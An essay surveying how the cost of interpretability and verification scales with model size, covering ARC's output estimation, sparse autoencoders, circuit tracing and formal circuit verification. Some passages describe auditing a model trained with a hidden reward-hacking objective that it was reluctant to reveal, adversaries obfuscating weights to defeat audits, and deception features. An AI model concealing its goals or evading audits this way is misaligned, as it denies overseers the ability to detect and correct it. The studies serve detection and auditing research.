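In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling would with the same compute. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to produce one such catastrophe. An auditor who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

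This saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC conjectures that every network has a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own size. The explanation is meant to guide an algorithm, so people might not be able to read it. A stronger version of the conjecture is that a second algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that would be roughly another $6\times10^{24}$ operations. This compute estimate is a hope, and nobody has yet measured the actual amount on a trained language model.

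The strongest results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from Gaussian inputs and compute summary statistics called cumulants for each layer's activations, using the cumulants of the layer before. The first-order cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

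The method resembles interval propagation, but it becomes more accurate as layers get wider, while interval bounds become looser. Interval bounds loosen because the worst-case sum grows with width. The typical sum stays the same size because most of its terms cancel, and averages become more predictable. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and small enough error, their best algorithm needs about $n$ times less compute than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mostly used ReLUs.

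At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using the compute of 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

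Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ and cumulants up to order $K$. With $K = 3$, going from four hidden layers to 32 at the same width would multiply that limit by 512.

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, set up a public competition to find better methods. The networks in its first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to wider, shallower networks to give cumulant methods a better chance. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that ARC's third-order method had a 46-fold advantage over sampling at four layers and a 1.3-fold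 advantage at 32. One team reduced that method's error at 32 layers by 77%, but the improved version was still about eight times less accurate than a carefully structured form of sampling.

### Trained networks and adversaries

These methods do not yet work on trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. ARC hopes to find out which ones matter by tracking how the weights change during training.

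Even a perfect estimator would give a probability for only one distribution of inputs, so it would protect no better than plain sampling against an adversary who chooses inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every input some probability. A uniform distribution over the 20-token prompts counted earlier gives each one a probability of about $10^{-94}$. To rule out even one faulty prompt, the estimate's error would have to be smaller than that. The rate claim would then be a region claim, covering every prompt, and an incorrect independence assumption in the estimator could hide the fault.

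An adversary could also tamper with the model. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that if someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to monitor training and record the model's structure as it forms, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights cannot do this.

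## How interpretability's cost grows with model size

To explain a trained language model, interpretability researchers train replacement networks to find its features. They then label the features, trace the circuits that connect them, and judge whether the resulting explanation is right. Training the replacement networks takes mostly compute, while tracing and judging have so far taken mostly people's time. The compute and time required grow at different rates as models get larger.

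### Training replacement networks

A sparse autoencoder with $n$ features, trained on activation vectors of $d$ numbers, has $nd$ weights in its encoder and another $nd$ in its decoder. As an illustration, take a model of width $d = 10{,}000$ and a dictionary (the usual word for a set of features) of 10 million:

$$2nd = 2 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{4} = 2\times10^{11} \text{ parameters per layer.}$$

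A standard transformer layer of that width has about $12d^2$ parameters, or 1.2 billion, so the autoencoder is about 170 times as large. Eighty such layers make a model of about 100 billion parameters, the size used in the earlier sampling example. Their 80 autoencoders would have 16 trillion parameters in total.

At six operations per parameter per token, training all 80 on 40 billion tokens each would take about $4\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly two thirds of the $6\times10^{24}$ needed to train the model itself. A billion features per layer would take a hundred times as much, even with no extra training data. These totals are based on invented sizes. An auditor who needs only one layer would use an eightieth of the compute.

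The number of features an auditor needs also depends on the model's size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a family of OpenAI models of increasing size, up to GPT-4. Their design keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k$ fixed, larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

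For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary of $n$ features grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Compute is proportional to features times tokens, so it grew roughly as $n^{1.65}$, and ten times as many features took about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues note that this relation must break down for very large dictionaries, because each feature would otherwise receive almost no training signal.

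They also fitted a formula for the error that remains after training. With $k = 32$, it reduces to

$$\text{unexplained share of variance} \approx 1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20 .$$

Adding features shrinks the left-hand term but not the 0.20. Halving the left-hand term takes about 70 times as many features and, if both fits hold that far, about a thousand times as much compute. Allowing 128 active features lowers the 0.20 only to 0.18. One possible reason for the 0.20 is that activations contain noise or other structure that a few active features cannot capture.

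### The errors that large autoencoders left

The largest autoencoder in that study had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. To measure its faithfulness, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older scale, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale because zeroing a layer does so much damage.

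In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Many of the autoencoders' features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features trained | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
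| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Better training can reduce the share of dead features, which was only 7% in the GPT-4 autoencoder.

The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set, even for that one layer. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model, and called this untenable. They also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, which makes it harder to audit for an unusual fault, because its feature may be among the last to appear.

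A dictionary needs to be built only once for each model. After that, finding the features relevant to a question often takes only a few well-chosen prompts, so the work of building the dictionary can be spread across several audits of the same model.

A newer kind of replacement network covers all the MLP layers at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature therefore needs one encoder vector and, in a model with $L$ layers, about $L/2$ decoder vectors on average. For $F$ features and $T$ training tokens, the compute is about

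$$6\,F d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)T .$$

This formula comes within 3% of Ameisen and colleagues' estimates when applied to the published dimensions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

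The larger model is about 4.5 times the size of the smaller one, and its transcoder would take 18 times as much compute. But Google trained the smaller model on about two trillion tokens and the larger on about eight trillion, so each transcoder would take only 1% to 2% of its model's training compute. These estimates depend on the dictionary sizes the researchers chose, and the two transcoders might not be equally faithful.

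### Labelling features

At one minute per feature, a person would need about 80 working years to label a single layer with 10 million features, so researchers have language models do it. A labelling model with 100 billion parameters that reads 5,000 tokens of examples per feature would use $10^{22}$ operations for one layer, about a fifth of the compute for training that layer's autoencoder in the example above. Labelling compute grows in proportion to the number of features, more slowly than training compute does.

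Checking the labels is harder. A good label has high recall, meaning it covers most cases where the feature is active, and high precision, meaning the feature is active in most cases the label covers. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every such case and scores well on a common automated test, but it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive. This kind of mistake gets more serious in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

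Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the researchers tried a cheap method that describes a feature by short patterns of tokens. It takes texts that activate the feature, finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it, and puts a wildcard wherever the exact token makes no difference. The resulting patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56% for one feature, but 6% and 5% for another. Many randomly sampled activations of the GPT-4 features did not fit one clear meaning.

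Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because researchers can try every pair of small numbers and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had based on example texts. They had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

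A larger dictionary can also make a concept harder to find. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. They therefore grouped related features by hand, which took a lot of work and probably lost information.

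### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Circuit analysis began with small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried it on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to that answer's letter. They needed a large model because a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the correct letter only 26% of the time on a standard set of four-option questions, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 68% of the time.

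Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, or 5,200 components in total. If one normalising factor is held fixed, the model's final scores are the sum of these components' contributions, so a single forward pass per question gives every component's direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. Copying the activations of these 45 from one question into the model's run on another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

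The researchers had less success working out what the components compute. The most interesting heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected that these heads use a general feature for "the $N$th item in a list", and built a simplified version of the heads to test this. The simplified version worked as well as the original on questions labelled A to D, but recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance when random letters replaced A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute.

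The tools for locating components thus worked on a much larger model, and running them took some forward passes. The explanation was partial and mainly covered the last stage of the circuit. It also took a lot of manual work, which the researchers wanted to automate.

### Circuit tracing and the hours per prompt

Ameisen and colleagues automated much of the search using cross-layer transcoders. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the 50% applies to less obvious predictions. Matching the original model is difficult partly because errors at one layer change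 the inputs to the next and can compound.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns. These steps guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two networks work in the same way. To test that, the researchers changed a feature's activation in both networks and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The agreement got much worse over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones.

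Each prompt produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges are those features' direct effects on one another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. The table shows four versions of the graph for one prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

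| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read therefore leaves out a substantial part of the computation, and even the largest of these is incomplete.

Graphs of this kind also don't explain why the model attends to one token and not another. Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model picked that option. Researchers had studied a similar question by hand in Chinchilla. Explaining attention requires looking at pairs of features, one from each of two tokens. If each token has a hundred active features, there are 10,000 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens.

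Producing a graph takes little compute, roughly one backward pass through the model for each active feature. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a model of 100 billion parameters, 5,000 passes would take about $5\times10^{16}$ operations, or less than a minute on an H100 at its peak rate. A text of 5,000 tokens has a hundred times as many active features, and each pass processes a hundred times as many tokens, so the same calculation would take about six days.

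Most of the work is in reading the graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts this at a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words. In the companion paper on Haiku, the same team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A person who spent three hours on each graph would need about 220 working years to explain all 147,351 rewordings of the medical question described at the start. Running the model on all of them would take far less time. Tracing is worthwhile for a region claim only if one explanation covers many prompts, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

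### The difficulty of finding a small circuit

Checking whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour on one prompt takes one forward pass, and checking a list of prompts takes one pass per prompt. Checking every input in a large region is a verification problem, with the difficulties described earlier.

Finding the smallest circuit that works is hard even for a single input. There are about $10^{111}$ ways to choose 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that the single-input problem is NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons. The problem is in a harder complexity class if the circuit has to work on every input. Many versions that accept an approximate answer are also intractable.

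They also identified weaker questions that a program can answer quickly. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, a working circuit with at least one component it needs. Suppose the full network shows the behaviour and an empty one doesn't. The search puts the components in any order and deletes the first half. If the behaviour survives, the search continues among the remaining components. If it disappears, the search restores the deleted components and deletes only half as many. Repeating this leads to a working circuit that fails when the next component is deleted. For 5,200 components, this takes about 13 tests.

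However, the circuit may still contain thousands of components that do nothing useful. It is little help to a reader who wants a short explanation, but it does identify one component to remove for someone who wants to disable the behaviour. As with the hardness results for verification, the intractable cases may be unlike the networks that companies train. Heuristics do find small circuits in practice, but they don't guarantee that those circuits are the smallest.

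### Judging an explanation

Someone still has to decide whether an explanation is right, and the field has no agreed procedure for doing so. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

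Such conflicts can arise from small choices. In activation patching, the technique used on Chinchilla, researchers decide which prompt to copy activations from and how to measure the effect. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring the effect in probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components look most important. They recommend repeating the experiment with several sets of prompts and running the method on a randomised network to confirm that it finds nothing. Each check multiplies the number of experiments needed to support a claim.

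An auditing game avoids part of this problem because its organisers know what the audit should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attacks through ordinary conversation. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

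Anthropic reports that the model was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked, but that interpretability methods uncovered features related to it. This is good evidence that these methods can find such features in at least one model. It doesn't show that the features were necessary for finding the goal, since the successful teams also had other methods, and sparse autoencoders later helped little in AuditBench. The game also had only one target, which did have a hidden objective, so the result doesn't show how much confidence an auditor should place in a search that finds nothing, or how the effort would change for a model ten times as large.

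Finding a suspicious feature in a model does not establish that the model has a fault. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for seeking power in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. Their most direct test used a prompt asking the model to forget a word, which it can't do, though its normal output says that it has. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they raised that feature to twice its usual maximum, the output changed to say that the model could not forget the word. The test showed that the feature could change the answer to this prompt, but it fell far short of explaining when the model is dishonest.

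### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* set Anthropic the goal of reaching a point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Meeting that goal takes more than showing that some problems exist, because "reliably" and "most" require some idea of what a search misses. Templeton and colleagues had earlier suggested a stronger conclusion, that suppressing certain features might give high assurance that Claude will not help anyone make weapons. They recognised that this assurance would have to hold for inputs unlike those they had studied. One encouraging sign was that features learned only from text also responded to images of the same things.

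In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can help researchers tell apart hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as whether the model is honest or only acting honest, and that this understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. His evidence includes the small circuits found in weight-sparse transformers. The figures above are a problem for this goal, but they come from particular methods, and he expects better ones.

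Nanda takes the opposite view of where to put effort. His team at Google DeepMind picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. A simple method might be to find a single direction in the activations that signals deception, which takes far less compute than building a dictionary of millions of features. But this method can detect only what the researchers thought to look for, so it supports a narrower conclusion. A dictionary can turn up features nobody expected, like the one for internal conflict.

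Stephen Casper argues that circuit researchers have chosen simple tasks whose mechanism a person can guess, whereas people use neural networks for tasks they can't program themselves. In his view, the hard part of explaining such networks is coming up with good hypotheses about how they work, and experts who do this by hand will not keep up as networks grow. He also doubts that interpretability will help much with verification, because networks so often fail after tiny changes to their inputs.

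One reply is that researchers don't need to automate everything, provided that human labour grows far more slowly than the network. If labour grew with the logarithm of the network's size, for example, each tenfold increase in size would add the same amount of work. The Chinchilla study partly supports this for locating components, but there is no comparable evidence for understanding them, since nobody has measured how many hours equally good explanations take at several model sizes.

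AI systems could also read the attribution graphs. If an AI interpreter with 100 billion parameters processed a million tokens per graph, covering all 147,351 rewordings of the medical question would take about $3\times10^{22}$ operations, or roughly a year on one H100, instead of 220 years of human work. But if the interpreter misread 1% of the graphs, about 1,500 prompts would have a wrong explanation, and a region claim must hold for every prompt in the region.

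## Verifiers applied to circuits and replacement networks

A verifier can check an explanation over a whole region of inputs, so nobody has to read a separate graph for every prompt. Researchers have tried this on circuits in small image networks and on the replacement networks that auditors use to interpret language models.

### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

Researchers usually test a circuit by giving every component outside it a substitute value, such as zero or its average activation, and comparing the result with the full network on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead required a match on every input in a region:

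$$|f_C(x;\alpha) - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's score for the correct label, $f_C(x;\alpha)$ is the circuit's score, $\alpha$ is the list of substitute values and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. The region $X$ consists of small boxes around three images of the same class.

A circuit can meet this condition and still depend on the choice of $\alpha$. Zero, for instance, may be a value that a component never takes. A second guarantee therefore keeps the image $x$ fixed and allows any substitute values $\alpha(z)$ that the full network produces for some input $z$ in the region:

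$$|f_C(x;\alpha(z)) - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in X .$$

Verifiers take a single network as input, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one larger network. For the first guarantee, both receive the same input, and the verifier checks that their scores differ by at most $\delta$. For the second, the full network receives $z$ and the circuit receives $x$, and extra connections copy the activations of the left-out components from the full network into the circuit.

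Pairing can make the bounds looser. Suppose the "circuit" keeps both neurons of the earlier network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. The circuit and the network are then identical, so the true difference between their outputs is zero. But CROWN relaxes each copy of a neuron separately. For the first neuron, the upper line on one copy is $(a+b)/2 + 1$ and the best lower line on the other is $(a+b)/2$, which leaves a possible difference of 1. The second neuron adds another 1, so CROWN bounds the difference at 2, and the verifier has to split neurons to prove that the outputs match.

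### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The full network always matches itself, so a circuit is useful only if it is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0 ,$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with $\oplus$. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit works if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input, with 0 in place of each missing component.

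| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

With all six components, removing $v_1$ breaks the circuit but removing $v_6$ changes nothing. In the second example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, so removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works alone. Neither $v_2$ nor $v_4$ works without the other, although $v_1$ would be a smaller circuit than the pair. (The paper's own example of quasi-minimality is the first five components. Removing any one of those breaks the circuit, so that example is locally minimal too.)

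Checking each candidate circuit takes one query to the verifier. For a network with $|G|$ components, the binary search described in the previous section finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log_2 |G|$ queries. A single pass that tries to remove each component once takes $|G|$ queries. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and takes at most $|G|(|G|+1)/2$ queries, which is of order $|G|^2$.

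A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks this property, since $v_1$ works but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined version of their two guarantees has the property under certain conditions. One condition is that if two partial sets of activations can each be produced by some input, a single input must be able to produce both. This condition is demanding, and the two-neuron network does not meet it, because one input sets the first neuron to 2 and another sets the second to 2, but no input does both.

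Finding the smallest circuit takes many more queries. The method is to look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components never breaks a circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons. With the paper's limit of 30 seconds per query and 14 queries running at once, checking them all could take almost four hours for one image. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower limit, which proves they were as small as possible.

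### What provable circuits cost

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks using alpha-beta-CROWN, limited to 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. The components were single neurons in the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters, and filters in the other three. A filter applies one small pattern detector across the whole image. The table compares single passes that tested each removal only on the three sample images with passes that verified it over the region.

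| Network | Components | Time, sampled | Time, verified | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that held over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |
| MNIST digits | 34 | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |

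Verification took between 2,000 and 18,000 times as long and added at most about three components on average. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, but the failure rate depends heavily on the definition of a match. When a match required only that the correct digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits held throughout the region.

The regions are also small, with each MNIST pixel allowed to change by up to 0.01 of the brightness range. At 0.05, the verified circuits kept about 29 of the 34 neurons, and each query took about 50 seconds on average. That is longer than the time limit on branch and bound, so many queries probably timed out. To stay sound, the search has to keep any component whose removal it cannot verify, so timeouts lead to larger circuits. An auditor would not know whether all 29 neurons were necessary or some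 remained because the verifier ran out of time.

Obtaining the guarantee about substitute values took longer on the larger networks. On CIFAR-10 it took 5,409 seconds per circuit, or 75 seconds per query, and the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they explain very little. Of the circuits found using zeros as substitutes, 38% to 58% held over the whole range of substitute values, depending on the network. These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of all checks on CIFAR-10.

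Dividing the times in the table by the number of components gives 18 to 41 seconds per query. The next table shows the total time at 20 seconds per query for the digit network and for two language models discussed earlier.

| Components | Binary search | Single pass | Repeated passes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (digit network) | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 5,200 (Chinchilla's attention heads and MLPs) | 4 minutes | 29 hours | 8.6 years |
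| 36,864 (GPT-2 small's MLP neurons) | 5 minutes | 8.5 days | 430 years |

The number of queries would be manageable for a single pass, but the 20 seconds is unrealistic because each query is a verification problem on the whole model and a copy of part of it. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of neurons to test and multiplies the work for CROWN's bounds by about eight, so a single pass takes about 16 times as much work even if the verifier never splits a neuron. Ten additional splits per query could multiply that by another 1,000. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that circuit methods based on proofs and verification still work only on small models.

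### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Researchers can verify circuits in larger models if they modify the model first. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Somani removed the model's layer normalisation, used piecewise-linear activation functions, and replaced the circuit's attention head with a short program that selects earlier tokens by fixed rules. The final circuit has three connections, and checking it on a list of 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. An earlier, more direct encoding took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt, so building it for all 1,280 would take about a week.

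Anyone could run the model on 1,280 prompts, so the proof adds little to that part of the claim. It does guarantee that small changes to the circuit's final activations never change the answer. But the guarantee applies to the rebuilt model, and the original may work differently. Before Somani installed any programs, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with the two attention heads selected for replacement switched off, so it had another way to do the task.

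Finding an exact circuit without rebuilding the model was harder. On a similar bracket task, one circuit was right on 255 of 256 new prompts. A later one was right on all 512 prompts in a fresh test, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that its decision about a component would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find the circuit. It runs any existing discovery method on many random subsamples of that dataset, then derives the guarantee by the same reasoning as randomised smoothing. The method needs no verifier, but a circuit can be stable in this sense and still be unfaithful to the model.

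### How rewording changes the leading features

Ladner and Althoff tested how replacement networks respond to rewording, using published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They took 1,000 sentences, picked a word with several meanings in each, and reworded the text before it. A minor rewording replaces one word with a dictionary synonym, a medium one replaces every content word, and for a major one a language model rewrites the sentence.

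For each sentence and layer, they recorded the activations at the chosen word under every rewording and found the smallest box containing them all. An attack then searched the box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from the original sentence's. The table shows the overlap between the two sets of features, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, so two sets of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

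| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
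| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap after major rewording was 0.05, or about two shared features out of 20.

These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because almost no point in a box corresponds to a sentence. If two versions of a sentence differ in all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions, their box has about $10^{231}$ corners, and the model produced only two of them. The paper's main example, which changes "someone" to "somebody" in a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, has the same weakness. Features for cell biology and mould growth dropped out of Gemma 2's top eight at a point that an attack had selected to suppress them, and the paper doesn't show that the reworded sentence itself has this effect.

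### Bounding the gap between a layer and its replacement

To measure faithfulness over the whole box, Ladner and Althoff build a difference network. For a transcoder it computes

$$g(h) = \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h),$$

and for a sparse autoencoder it computes $h$ minus the reconstruction of $h$. A verifier based on zonotopes tries to prove that every entry of $g(h)$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ for every $h$ in the box. The search usually starts at $\delta = 100$, halves it after each success and doubles it after each failure, then closes in on the smallest value it can prove. Separately, an attack looks for the largest difference it can find. The true worst case lies between the two results.

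Because replacement networks are so wide, this is slow if done naively. For a model of width $d$ and a dictionary of $D$ features, giving every feature its own unknown takes about $dD^2$ multiplications. The researchers avoid this by noting that the relaxation replaces each feature's activation function with a line of slope $m_i$ plus an error interval. The replacement's encoder, slopes and decoder then multiply into one small table,

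$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,W_{\text{enc}},$$

with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The work falls to about $d^2D$, a saving of 32 times for GPT-2 ($d = 768$, $D = 24{,}576$) and 64 times for Llama 3.2 ($d = 2{,}048$, $D = 131{,}072$).

The median run took 1.4 minutes on a laptop for one sentence and one layer, so all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 17 minutes for one word in one sentence. By the formula, a Llama layer needs 38 times as many multiplications as a GPT-2 layer. The previous section's illustrative 100-billion-parameter model has a width of 10,000 and 10 million features per layer, so one bound would take $10^{15}$ multiplications per layer. The processor assumed earlier would finish all 80 layers in about 2.2 hours. Like CROWN, the method avoids exponential growth by accepting loose bounds.

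The bounds were too loose, or the gaps too large, for most uses. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's certified gap was below 1, but Ladner and Althoff found that rewording the text changed the model's own activations by about as much. The gap widened in later layers in all five models. The differences found by attacks grew too, so loose bounds alone can't explain the increase. But the researchers measured gaps in absolute units, and activations often grow with depth, so part of the increase may come from larger activations rather than a worse fit.

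In Llama's autoencoder, the bounds loosen as the region grows. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 most active features, and a feature is undecided if it might be among them at some points in the region and not at others. Undecided features loosen the bounds much as unstable neurons do. The table gives medians for layer 1.

| Rewording | Undecided features, of 131,072 | Largest gap an attack found | Certified gap |
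|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Medium | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Major | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The certified gap is about four times the attack's result for minor rewording and ten times for major rewording, where nearly every feature in the dictionary is undecided.

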